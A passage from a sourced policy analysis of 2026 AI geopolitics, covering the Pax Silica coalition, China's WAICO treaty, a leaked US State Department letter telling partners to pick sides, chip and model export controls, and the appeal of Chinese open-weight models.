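Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was still using the number 38 on 9 November, Xinhua reported, and the commentary in Economic Daily repeated it six days later. *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026) also used it, describing China as the first of the 38 founding members to approve the treaty.

This suggests that nobody else had signed since mid-August, but does not prove it. All three refer to "founding members", a title that Chinese officials may reserve for the countries that signed in the first few weeks. If so, the number would stay at 38 however many others signed later. However, the foreign ministry announced the signatures of 31 July on the same day and would have had good reason to publicise new ones, particularly after the American draft letter became public. Still, the obscurity of the 38th signatory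 shows that a country can sign without much publicity.

WAICO probably gained 29 signatories in one day, nine more within four weeks, and none in the almost four months to early December. American pressure could have contributed to the halt. But the governments keenest on WAICO had probably signed by August anyway, and the rest had little reason to hurry while the organization had no budget or working secretariat.

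## What Pax Silica asks of countries and what the United States can offer them

A country joins Pax Silica by signing the Pax Silica Declaration. A second text, the AI Opportunity Statement, deals with AI policy, and countries can sign it without joining the coalition. Neither text contains a budget, a voting procedure or a promise that a government could hold the United States to. American officials can offer more valuable things, above all licences for advanced chips and access to the best models, but they grant or refuse these separately.

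### The Pax Silica Declaration

The *Pax Silica Declaration*, available from the Lithuanian government, is barely two pages long. Its signatories declare a "shared vision" of closer economic partnership. They encourage joint work on every layer of the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data networks and frontier models, and they expect private companies to provide much of the money and ideas.

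The security passages are more demanding. Signatories intend to strengthen investment security, which usually means screening foreign bids for sensitive companies. They also want to coordinate against "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices", cooperate to protect sensitive technologies, and build trusted cables and data centres. The text does not mention China, but American officials regularly accuse China of overcapacity and dumping, and by a "trusted" network they generally mean one without Huawei equipment.

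In return, the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This is the closest the text comes to a promise of chips or models, but it only says that signatories will try. Because the Declaration is non-binding, they do not need to ratify it and can ignore it without breaking international law.

Signatories also keep their own export rules, since they agree to cooperate on enforcing "our respective policies" rather than a common policy. This matters to the Netherlands, which joined in June 2026 despite a dispute over further limits on the Dutch company ASML's sales to China. Dutch officials can point to this wording if American diplomats cite the Declaration as a reason to tighten those limits.

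Nothing in the Declaration prevents a signatory from joining WAICO or using Chinese models. American officials could argue that a country that does so is no longer a "trusted partner", since the text doesn't define the term. But they would be adding a condition that the other signatories did not accept when they signed.

The table shows when each signatory joined.

| Date | New signatories | Total |
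|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| February 2026 | India | 10 |
| March 2026 | Sweden | 11 |
| April 2026 | Finland, Philippines | 13 |
| May 2026 | Norway | 14 |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 24 |
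| 31 July 2026 | Italy | 25 |

Italy was the 25th country to sign. Its special envoy for new technologies signed in Brindisi alongside the American ambassador, according to the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Italy joins the Pax Silica* (2026). The ministry does not number the signatories, but adding Italy to the 24 from June gives 25, the total ITIF reported two weeks later. Some published lists also include Paraguay and Portugal, which would make 27, but those two may have signed only the AI Opportunity Statement.

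### The AI Opportunity Statement

The Statement, officially the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is mainly about regulation and business. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories support "pro-innovation regulation" that lets companies test and deploy AI. They plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips. They also want to expand access to compute, promote trusted AI models, both open and closed, and make it easier for venture capital to cross borders.

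MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. This goes further than the wording, which does not commit signatories to repeal or avoid any particular law. Italy signed it, as Decode39's *Italy joins AI Opportunity declaration at Pax Silica Summit* reported, although it is subject to the EU's AI Act, one of the strictest AI laws in the world. A government could regulate AI heavily and still argue that clear rules attract investment.

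In a more specific sentence, the signatories say they will explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. For Japan or South Korea, this could mean selling memory chips or equipment as part of an American-led package. A signatory without much of an AI industry would have little to contribute and would more likely be a customer.

The State Department published the names of all 35 signatories on 26 June, according to MLex. Besides Italy, they include India, as Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) reported. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also signed, but mistakenly describes all 35 countries as members of Pax Silica.

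The Declaration had only 24 signatories at the time. Even if all of them also signed the Statement, at least 11 of the Statement's 35 signatories were outside the coalition. Bahrain's ambassador signed the Statement, but Bahrain had not joined Pax Silica. Italy joined only at the end of July. The State Department's draft letter to the Statement's signatories would therefore have reached at least ten governments that had never signed the Declaration. These governments had backed growth-friendly AI policy and some joint projects, which is a weak reason to tell them to stay out of a Chinese organisation.

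### A smaller group signs a third text

On 15 November 2026 ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, at a "Founders Retreat" that Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg convened. The ten listed in Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) were also the first ten to sign the Pax Silica Declaration: its seven founders, plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. The 15 that joined Pax Silica from March onwards, including the EU and all the European countries except the United Kingdom, did not sign the San Francisco declaration.

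The ten governments expressed concern about economic coercion, supply disruptions and unauthorised transfers of technology, again without naming China. They proposed five working groups on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. If the groups meet regularly, they could give Pax Silica something like a permanent structure, which the two earlier texts do not provide.

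Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, called the result an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the group is smaller than Pax Silica. It leaves out the Netherlands, whose ASML machines are as hard to replace as anything the ten countries make. It is unclear whether the countries left out can join the working groups later.

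### The Pax Fund and the Panama pilot

In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a fund for critical minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Officials hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, would add more. The announcement did not release any money, and the department still had to agree the allocation with Congress. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much had been appropriated or spent by mid-November.

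According to Tanner and colleagues, the Pax Fund draws on an international technology security fund created by the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Partner countries would therefore be getting existing money put to a new use. The fund's $250 million is also small for this industry. Shared equally among the other 24 signatories, it would give each about $10 million. Private AI investment in the United States is more than a thousand times as large as the whole fund, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index.

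The first planned use is a platform for tracking shipments. On 1 July the State Department invited applications for three cooperative agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. A cooperative agreement is a grant under which the agency stays closely involved in the work. Bureaucracy Times dates the invitation to 12 August, with a deadline eight days later, but this is probably the date of a revised notice, because Tanner and colleagues described the invitation in an article published on 11 August.

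The pilot would begin with Panama's ports and customs authorities. Companies that ship semiconductors, AI equipment or critical minerals would obtain a credential, and the platform would attach a cryptographic record of origin to each shipment. Software would compare this record with cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping data, and use AI to estimate the shipment's risk. Qualifying cargo would clear faster, leaving inspectors more time for the rest. Customs officers would still decide under their own country's law. If the pilot worked, the State Department would extend it to other Pax Silica economies.

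This could help both governments. Panama earns much of its income from moving other countries' goods and would get a faster customs system. American officials would see more clearly where controlled technology goes, which should make chip smuggling harder. But Bureaucracy Times raises reasonable questions about who could see the commercial data, how companies would correct errors in the AI's assessments, and what would happen to shippers that failed to qualify.

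The programme's total budget is unclear. Three agreements at the maximum would cost $150 million, but the State Department told applicants that its "up to $50 million" covers both the pilot and any expansion, so $50 million is probably the limit for everything. The public listing gives the estimated total funding as $0, possibly because the field was left blank. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm any awards.

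### Private investment and the Philippine hub

American officials expect companies to supply far more money than the government. The June summit brought together AI companies, investors and officials from at least two dozen countries looking for deals (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026). The European Commission also said Pax Silica would create opportunities for European business. A government that joins gets introductions to investors, but the investors still decide where to put their money. They will care more about electricity prices, permits and courts than about whether a country has signed a declaration.

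The largest project announced so far shows that investment can come with demands that are not in the texts. In April 2026 the United States and the Philippines presented plans for a 4,000-acre industrial zone at New Clark City, north of Manila. The head of the Philippine agency responsible for the land said in May that American officials had asked that the zone operate under US law and that their personnel have diplomatic immunity. The Philippine government refused. Helberg denied that the United States had sought immunity and said it wanted legal certainty for investors.

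Farmers' groups oppose the zone because they expect to lose land, and environmental groups worry about its use of water and electricity. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people protested in November, but still describes the hub as a proposal. For a government considering a similar project, the drawback of Pax Silica may be the terms for land and jurisdiction, which it would have to negotiate after joining.

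### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program offers countries a more direct way to obtain American technology. President Trump created it by executive order in July 2025. The order told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. The government can provide loans, guarantees and diplomatic help for the packages it selects. In principle, a health ministry with few engineers could buy a working system from one group of suppliers instead of assembling the parts itself.

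Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, argued at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that governments should adopt AI quickly and seek strategic autonomy without trying to make everything themselves. In the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he defines AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". The same month, the Peace Corps launched a Tech Corps to send people with AI skills abroad.

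Kratsios is right that almost no country can realistically be fully self-sufficient. But a country that buys chips, cloud services and models together from American companies concentrates its dependence on one supplier and one government.

Carnegie Endowment analysts writing about India treat Pax Silica as the front end of this effort to promote American technology. Indian commentators had concentrated on semiconductors, and some saw the coalition as a club whose members could control access to chips. But according to Carnegie, the State Department had always presented it as more about AI. If Carnegie is right, the programme is the part of the American offer that a country without mines or chip factories would notice most. It is unclear how many packages, if any, had reached a foreign customer by December 2026.

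### Licences for advanced chips

The Commerce Department decides whether companies may export advanced AI chips to countries covered by the controls. It can refuse a licence, limit the number of chips, or set conditions on where they go and who uses them. In May 2025 the department said it would scrap a Biden administration rule that would have set export caps by country group. Governments have since had to rely more on individual negotiations. American officials can also renegotiate the terms later, because a buyer that wants to keep up needs new chips every year or two.

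The United Arab Emirates has gained a lot from such negotiations. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia GB300 chips. In 2026 the United States relaxed chip restrictions for the Emirates after the country's support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) quotes American officials praising the Emirates' "courage" around the June summit.

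The Emirates had signed the Pax Silica Declaration in January, but the headline gave military support as the reason. There is even stronger reason to doubt that membership matters much in the case of Saudi Arabia, which has not signed the Declaration but whose company Humain received the same authorisation as G42 in November 2025. A country can therefore get advanced chips without joining, presumably if it has enough money and a close enough relationship with Washington. Smaller signatories with neither may not get many chips by joining.

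The buyer may also have to accept close supervision. In February 2026 G42 proposed a system that would show continuously where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. According to Middle East AI News, the system would rely on cryptographic tracking instead of periodic audits, and G42 suggested it as a model for other Pax Silica countries. It would help ease American concerns that chips sold to the Gulf might end up serving Chinese customers, but it would also give a foreign government a lot of information about a country's data centres.

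American policy towards China weakens the appeal of these licences. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* criticised the administration for allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in the week of Pax Silica's launch. The H200 is much more capable than the H20, which officials had licensed in August. A partner that gives up Chinese business to secure American chips will reasonably ask why China can buy them too. The United States may answer that the newest chips remain off limits to China, but that leaves partners only a generation or two ahead.

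### Access to American frontier models

The United States can also restrict who uses its best models, as it did in June 2026. Foreign access to Anthropic's latest models had become a diplomatic issue by the G7 summit in Évian, where leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. The scheme would cover models from Anthropic and similar companies, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

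The dispute fit poorly with the rest of American policy. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing certain frontier models, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. On 25 and 26 June, American officials hosted the summit where 34 other countries endorsed wider access to AI. Five days later Cameron Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, published a Brookings article arguing that the administration's "embargo" on Anthropic's latest models "scorches its hopes to export American AI".

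Kerry's argument is persuasive because access to a model is easier to take away than a chip. If relations deteriorate, a country that has installed 10,000 chips can keep using them until they wear out, while a ministry that uses a closed model over the internet can lose it the same afternoon. This gives American officials a very fast way to put pressure on a country, but each use of it gives other customers a reason to keep an alternative, such as an open-weight Chinese model on their own servers.

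There is a reasonable case for some restrictions, because the strongest models can help attackers break into computer systems and a government may want to know who is using them. A trusted-partner scheme could also make access a reward for cooperation, one more attractive than anything in the Pax Silica texts. But the G7 and Pax Silica have different members, so American officials would have to decide which group to reward. Canada and France belong to the G7 but have not signed the Declaration, and most of the Declaration's signatories are outside the G7.

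It is unclear how the dispute over Anthropic's models ended, or whether the G7 scheme went any further. Even if foreign customers fully regained normal access, neither Pax Silica text would prevent the United States from restricting the next model.

### The criticism that Pax Silica lacks money and a plan

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of ORF America, a Washington think tank, summarizes the main complaints about the initiative. Critics have called it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and have questioned a membership that excludes Canada and Mexico. Bean nonetheless considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind, though he noted that no clear partnerships between governments and companies had been announced and called for concrete results by December 2026.

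Helberg responds that the looseness is deliberate. In June he told the news agency IANS that Pax Silica is "very flexible" and a "two-way street", so that participating countries can help shape its priorities, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). He added, "We want tangible projects," and cited the Panama platform, the Philippine zone and Foundry School, which is to develop an advanced manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University.

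The table shows how far these and the other main initiatives had got.

| Initiative | Announced | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Fund, $250 million | March 2026 | No confirmed spending by mid-November |
| Philippine industrial zone, 4,000 acres | April 2026 | Still a proposal in mid-November |
| Panama shipment platform, up to $50 million | June 2026 | No confirmed award by 17 November |
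| Foundry School with Stanford | June 2026 | Launch announced, results unknown |
| Five working groups | November 2026 | Proposed |

On this evidence, Pax Silica had not met Bean's deadline. Some of the delay is normal, since a factory or mine takes years to build and the initiative was only a year old. Pax Silica also compares reasonably well with WAICO, which had not published a budget. Foundry School may be further along than the table suggests, because a curriculum attracts less attention than a 4,000-acre building site.

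The lack of a plan is harder to excuse than the lack of finished projects. In its explanatory statement for the 2027 financial year, the Senate Appropriations Committee, which helps decide the State Department's budget, has called for a strategy covering Pax Silica and foreign AI supply chains. Bureaucracy Times points out that this is committee guidance, not an enacted requirement, and that a broad strategy might still omit who gets the money. Helberg's flexibility lets diplomats add projects as partners suggest them, but a finance minister deciding whether to build a power station for American data centres needs to know how much investment will come and when.

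## The State Department's draft letter and what followed

The American demand became public through a leak on 14 August 2026, when *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026) described an internal State Department draft that Reuters had seen, along with comments from an unnamed US official. Only a few sentences of the draft are public, and much of what people later said about it goes beyond them.

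### What the draft contains

In its draft letter, the State Department urged governments to "choose deliberately" on AI, writing that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It called signing the Pax Silica Declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and said a country could not combine this commitment with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

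The draft does not mention China, and Stanciuc notes that it does not name WAICO. There is little doubt about the target, but the wording leaves a government that has signed both texts room to argue. Kazakhstan could say that WAICO, which deals with training and governance, does not duplicate Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains. It could also say that the only firm duty in the WAICO Agreement is to pay an annual contribution, which conflicts with nothing in the Declaration. American officials could answer that WAICO is supposed to align its members' technical standards, and that Chinese standards for data centres would be hard to reconcile with Pax Silica's "trusted" networks. The quoted passages do not specify who would settle such a disagreement.

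The list of addressees is also odd, because the quoted warning is about the Pax Silica Declaration, but the department addressed the draft to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, or at most 34 governments without the United States itself. At least ten of them had not signed the Declaration, so the department was telling them to honour a commitment they had never made. For them, the letter could only be a warning about what joining Pax Silica would involve.

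Most of the other recipients had no WAICO membership to give up either. Kazakhstan is the only Pax Silica country among the 37 known signatories of the WAICO Agreement. Martina reported that its membership in both had set off "alarm bells in Washington". The letter would have made Kazakhstan choose immediately and told the other Pax Silica partners not to join WAICO.

### Who threatened exclusion

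The story's best-known claim is that countries joining China's framework would be excluded from the American coalition. Martina's opening sentence attributes this claim jointly to the official and the draft, but none of the quoted lines contains it.

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Countries should "choose deliberately" on AI | Quoted from the draft |
| Pax Silica is incompatible with conflicting "duplicative initiatives" | Quoted from the draft |
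| "You can't have it both ways" | The unnamed official, explaining why colleagues drafted the letter |
| A country that signs up for a Chinese-designed initiative is hard to see as a credible "trusted partner" | The unnamed official |
| Countries that also join China's framework will be excluded | Reuters' paraphrase of the official and the draft |
| The aim is to starve China of resources | Reuters' own explanation, attributed to nobody |

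The threat may come from a passage that Reuters did not quote, or the official may have made it in conversation. A threat in a letter to 34 governments would be American policy, while the official was speaking anonymously about a matter still under internal discussion. The quoted text comes close to a threat, because saying that one commitment "cannot be held" alongside another implies that a country must give one up. But it leaves open whether American officials would remove the country, ask it to leave WAICO or do nothing.

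Later accounts were less careful. Lazarus (2026), in *The U.S. government wants allies to pick a side*, attributed the exclusion warning to the draft alone and called the move "explicitly designed" to starve China of chips, models and minerals. That motive is plausible, but the quoted text does not state it. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, correctly reported that the draft was undated and that Reuters could not establish when it would be sent, but also described the 35 signatories as "now receiving the letter".

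### How a country could be excluded from a non-binding coalition

The copy of the Pax Silica Declaration published by the Lithuanian government contains no clause on exclusivity, suspension or expulsion, so American officials could not cite a rule that Kazakhstan had broken. The declaration also creates no body that could decide whether to remove a country.

They would not really need one, because the Declaration gives signatories no legal rights. The State Department could stop inviting a country to summits, drop it from the published list of partners and leave it out of new projects. The other signatories would have no vote on this, but they would not have to do the same. Japanese companies, for example, could keep buying Kazakh minerals, and the Japanese government could go on calling Kazakhstan a partner.

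Stanciuc interprets the letter as an attempt to make up for the framework being non-binding. It could do so only in part, because by sending a letter one signatory can tell the others how it will use the benefits it controls, but cannot change what they agreed to.

Those benefits were modest in August. Pax Silica members have access to shared investment opportunities, according to Martina, while countries that signed only the AI Opportunity Statement have agreed on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision". The second group would therefore lose little by being excluded beyond the chance to join later. A full member could lose its share of the $250 million Pax Silica Fund, but three months later Bureaucracy Times could not establish that the department had spent any of it. The working groups, from which American officials could also exclude a country, were not proposed until November.

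The cargo platform planned for Panama, which the State Department calls the Silicon Highway, might eventually make exclusion a greater disadvantage. If the platform spread to other ports and their customs authorities agreed, companies from an excluded country could have to wait for inspections while their competitors' shipments went through.

The United States has stronger means of pressure outside Pax Silica, chiefly chip licences, export loans and access to frontier models. It can use these against coalition members, and it can keep selling chips to countries it has excluded. Saudi Arabia received a large chip authorisation without signing the Declaration. A government worried about the letter would want to know whether the Commerce Department also intended to act on it, and nothing in the Reuters report suggests that it did.

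Excluding Kazakhstan would also have a downside for the United States. American officials had celebrated its accession in June because they want its critical minerals to reduce their dependence on China. If exclusion pushed Kazakhstan to sell more of those minerals to Chinese buyers, it would defeat the purpose Reuters gives for the letter.

### The October test: "substantively engaging"

In August the State Department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". Two months later it made the demand on the record, telling the Associated Press that a country would not count as one of the coalition's "trusted partners" if it was "substantively engaging" in initiatives that promoted a "competing vision for super intelligence". ABC News carried the report on 25 October. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new preferred term for AI, so the statement covers existing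 AI as well as any more powerful future technology.

The unnamed official also used the phrase "competing vision" in August, which suggests that the official's view had become the department's position. But the August draft, as quoted, was about membership, while the October statement is about engagement. The department did not define "engagement," and the change could help or hurt a country depending on what that country does.

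A country that has only signed the WAICO Agreement has a good case that it is not substantively engaged. In October the treaty was probably not in force, so there was no Council to vote in and no contribution to pay. Kazakhstan could keep its signature, put off ratification and describe its involvement as symbolic. That argument would be harder to make if it ratified, paid its share of the budget or sent officials to work in the Secretariat. It would be harder still if Kazakhstan adopted WAICO standards for its public data centres, because that would affect the networks Pax Silica is supposed to protect.

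The new wording could also apply to governments that never signed. WAICO's Council can admit non-members as observers, and a country could send hundreds of engineers to WAICO's courses without joining. Neither would count as membership under the draft's wording, but both might count as engagement under the new one. Still, it is hard to imagine American officials breaking with an ally over a training course.

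It is less clear whether buying Chinese technology would count. The statement refers to "initiatives", so a tax office downloading an open-weight model from China probably would not count. American officials may still care more about such purchases than about WAICO membership. Decode39, an Italian publication, wrote after the leak that joining Pax Silica had already settled Italy's strategic choice, and that the next test was making sure the rest of the state acted accordingly. On that view, a government that has never considered joining WAICO could still fall short because of what its ministries and state-owned companies buy.

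The statement's other important term is "trusted partners", which the Declaration also uses but does not define. The department can therefore deny a country that status while leaving its signature in place. This would be the easiest form of exclusion to carry out and the hardest for outsiders to notice, because nobody would have to announce anything.

A vague test lets officials tolerate Kazakhstan while discouraging others, and lets them change their minds later. But it works less well as a deterrent, because a finance ministry that wants to stay on good terms with Washington cannot tell from the statement whether ratification, a training programme or a data-centre contract would mean losing American chips. It has to ask, and different officials may give it different answers.

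### How Chinese officials and state media replied

The Chinese embassy in Washington gave the first official reply. It had not responded when Reuters first published the story, but the updated version in The Jerusalem Post quotes an embassy spokesperson who objected to politicizing trade and technology. The spokesperson said that doing so would hold back AI around the world and benefit nobody.

China's foreign ministry responded on 19 August, when a reporter asked about the letter at a regular briefing. Spokesperson Lin Jian said that countries had the right to choose partners according to their own conditions and development needs, and that China firmly opposed taking sides and bloc confrontation over AI, according to Xinhua, the state news agency. Lin also called for respect for each country's "digital sovereignty", a phrase Reuters used in its headline, *China urges respect for digital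 sovereignty in AI race* (2026). Caixin Global's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)* (2026) summarised the reply similarly. A longer version from the state broadcaster CCTV adds that AI is the shared product of human wisdom.

Lin did not announce any countermeasure or threaten countries that sided with the United States. China loses little by holding back, since few of the closest American allies were ever likely to join WAICO. Every country that belongs to both coalitions also makes WAICO look less like a bloc. China gains from telling countries that they do not have to choose, as long as those that do choose would mostly pick the United States.

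State media were harsher. The Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily, ran *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), which quoted Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies accusing Washington of drawing "a digital curtain" through the global market. The newspaper's Chinese-language report, which the news site ifeng appended to CCTV's text, quoted Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry's institute, who called the either-or demand irrational because no country could manage AI's development and safety alone. A party newspaper chose both commentators, and their views are not official statements.

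Hu Qimu, who works for a Chinese forum on the digital economy, told the newspaper that shutting China out would raise costs and push it to build an AI industry that relied less on Western technology, which would eventually hurt American companies. This is a serious objection to export controls, and Huawei's growing chip business supports it, although the gap between the best American and Chinese models widened during the autumn. The objection applies less to the letter, because Kazakhstan's departure from WAICO would not deprive Chinese laboratories of any chips, and so would not give them a new reason to find substitutes.

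The embassy replied again in October, this time telling the Associated Press that China and the United States should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that "AI should not be owned by major countries". That position was awkward because Reuters had reported in August that the Chinese government was itself considering limits on foreign access to its leading models. After the San Francisco declaration in November, Science and Technology Daily returned to the argument about costs, writing that American companies would lose markets and opportunities to apply their technology if China were excluded.

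### What had happened by early December

By early December, there was still no public report that the State Department had sent the letter. A repost of Xinhua's 19 August dispatch on the Chinese portal Sina says the Americans had already written to the signatories, but the version on Xinhua's own page says only that they planned to. The two texts have the same authors and are otherwise nearly identical, so either Xinhua corrected an early version or someone made a copying error. Both attribute the claim to press reports, which at that point meant the Reuters story about an unsent draft.

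The department may still have sent the letter. Governments rarely publish such correspondence, and recipients that wanted good relations with both powers would have had reason to keep it private. Ambassadors may also have delivered the message in person, leaving no document to leak. It is equally possible that the leak made the letter unnecessary. All 34 governments could read the warning in the press, and the department did not have to decide what to do to a country that ignored it.

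No country is known to have lost its place in Pax Silica or to have withdrawn from either coalition because of the demand. In late October, the Associated Press still described Kazakhstan as a member of both, in the same report that described the department's new test. By then, American officials had known about the double membership for three months.

Kazakhstan was not among the ten countries that signed the San Francisco declaration on 15 November, but this is weak evidence of a penalty. The event was a retreat for founders, and all seven countries that launched Pax Silica signed. Germany and the Netherlands did not sign either. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, cites a Bloomberg report that those two and Sweden were expected to sign within days. It is unclear whether they did, and Science and Technology Daily still counted nine American partners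 on 25 November. If most of Pax Silica's later members sign and Kazakhstan does not, exclusion will become more plausible, though the Kazakh government might also decide not to sign for fear of annoying China.

The meetings between President Trump and President Xi do not seem to have softened the American position much. The October statement used a looser test than the draft, but it was the first time the department had made the demand openly, and it came less than a month before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. American officials went ahead with the San Francisco signing only days before that meeting, but they avoided naming China in the text, as they had in the draft letter and the original Declaration.

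The November declaration instead defines two kinds of assets that the signatories intend to protect, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). One is sensitive technology, including software, materials and manufacturing knowledge whose theft or transfer could give a hostile power a military or economic advantage. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy grids and communications networks. The State Department said this gave the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

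These commitments concern what a country does with its technology and infrastructure, whatever organisations it belongs to. A government that let a Chinese company run the data systems of a major port would find it hard to reconcile that with the declaration, even if it had not joined WAICO. One that had signed the WAICO Agreement but kept Chinese suppliers out of its ports and chip plants could fairly claim to have met the baseline. If the working groups turn the declaration into specific rules, partners will have a clearer idea of what the United States expects than either the draft letter or the October statement gives them.

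## What China offers: open models, training and the sovereignty argument

The most useful thing China offers other countries is open AI models. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and anyone can download them for free, including a ministry in a Pax Silica country. A government does not have to sign the WAICO Agreement to get them. The Chinese government also offers training places, cooperation centres and a doctrine of digital sovereignty, under which countries may choose their own technology. So far, outsiders can measure only the spread of the models, and only roughly.

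### Why an open-weight model suits a government with little money

Suppose an agriculture ministry wants a service that answers farmers' questions in several local languages. If it used a closed American model, it would have to send every question to the developer's servers and pay for each answer. It could instead download an open-weight model's weights for free and use them under the attached licence. Chinese open-weight models usually have permissive licences. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, 81% of the 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American models of that size. Both licences let users modify the model, redistribute it and sell what they build with it.

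The ministry can then install the model on its own computers, so the farmers' questions never leave the country. This matters even more for medical or tax records. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists cost, privacy, security and the ability to audit and modify a model among the reasons organisations adopt open models.

The next step is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on local text or recordings. Small languages bring AI companies little revenue, so their speakers often have to do this work themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori. It also describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, even without the signal they would need to reach a closed model on a distant server.

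Finally, the ministry can keep the model if relations worsen. The developer can withhold the next version, but it cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The American restrictions on Anthropic's models that summer made this advantage easy to understand. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) describes the restrictions as a "brief ban".

Governments that pay someone else to run an open model can also save money. The Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-5.2 has a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). The saving on a completed task can be smaller. In a software engineering test, the newer GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks at an average cost of $3.99, while Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41.

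Open models did much worse at scientific research. 凤凰网 reports that on a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and most of the other open models scored under 10%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. This gap would matter to a national research institute but not to the agriculture ministry.

### The chips, electricity and engineers it still needs

The cost of running a model depends mainly on its size. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters, which take up 27 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Engineers can compress them to about half that size with some loss of quality. A single high-end graphics card can hold the compressed version. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs about 100 times as much memory as Qwen3.8-27B at the same precision.

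One card can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a national service would need many, along with cooling and reliable electricity. Most of the best chips come from American companies, so a country that chooses a Chinese model may still need an American export licence. According to 凤凰网, 41.6% of the leading models in Hugging Face's autumn report were linked to Nvidia hardware. About half came without any information about training hardware, so the Nvidia-linked models made up roughly four-fifths of those with any disclosed.

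The ministry also needs people to choose a model, check its answers in each language and repair security flaws, and it must keep paying them after the free download. A government without such staff would probably buy a finished service from a cloud company and give up much of the independence that made the open model attractive.

### What the download figures show

In August 2026, Alibaba announced that its Qwen models had passed three billion downloads in six months. News reports compared this with 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta, from Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open models. Alibaba's figure and the other two come from different sources and cover different periods.

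| Figure | What it covers | Who counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 billion | Qwen worldwide | Alibaba | Six months to mid-August 2026 |
| 2,045 million | Qwen on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | January to July 2026 |
| 418 million | Google on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 2026, presumably also to July |
| 227 million | Meta on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 2026, presumably also to July |

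Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, wrote that all these download figures came from Hugging Face's report and covered the same period. Stanciuc also attributed the three billion figure to Hugging Face, but presented the smaller figures as downloads of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, although they are totals for the two companies.

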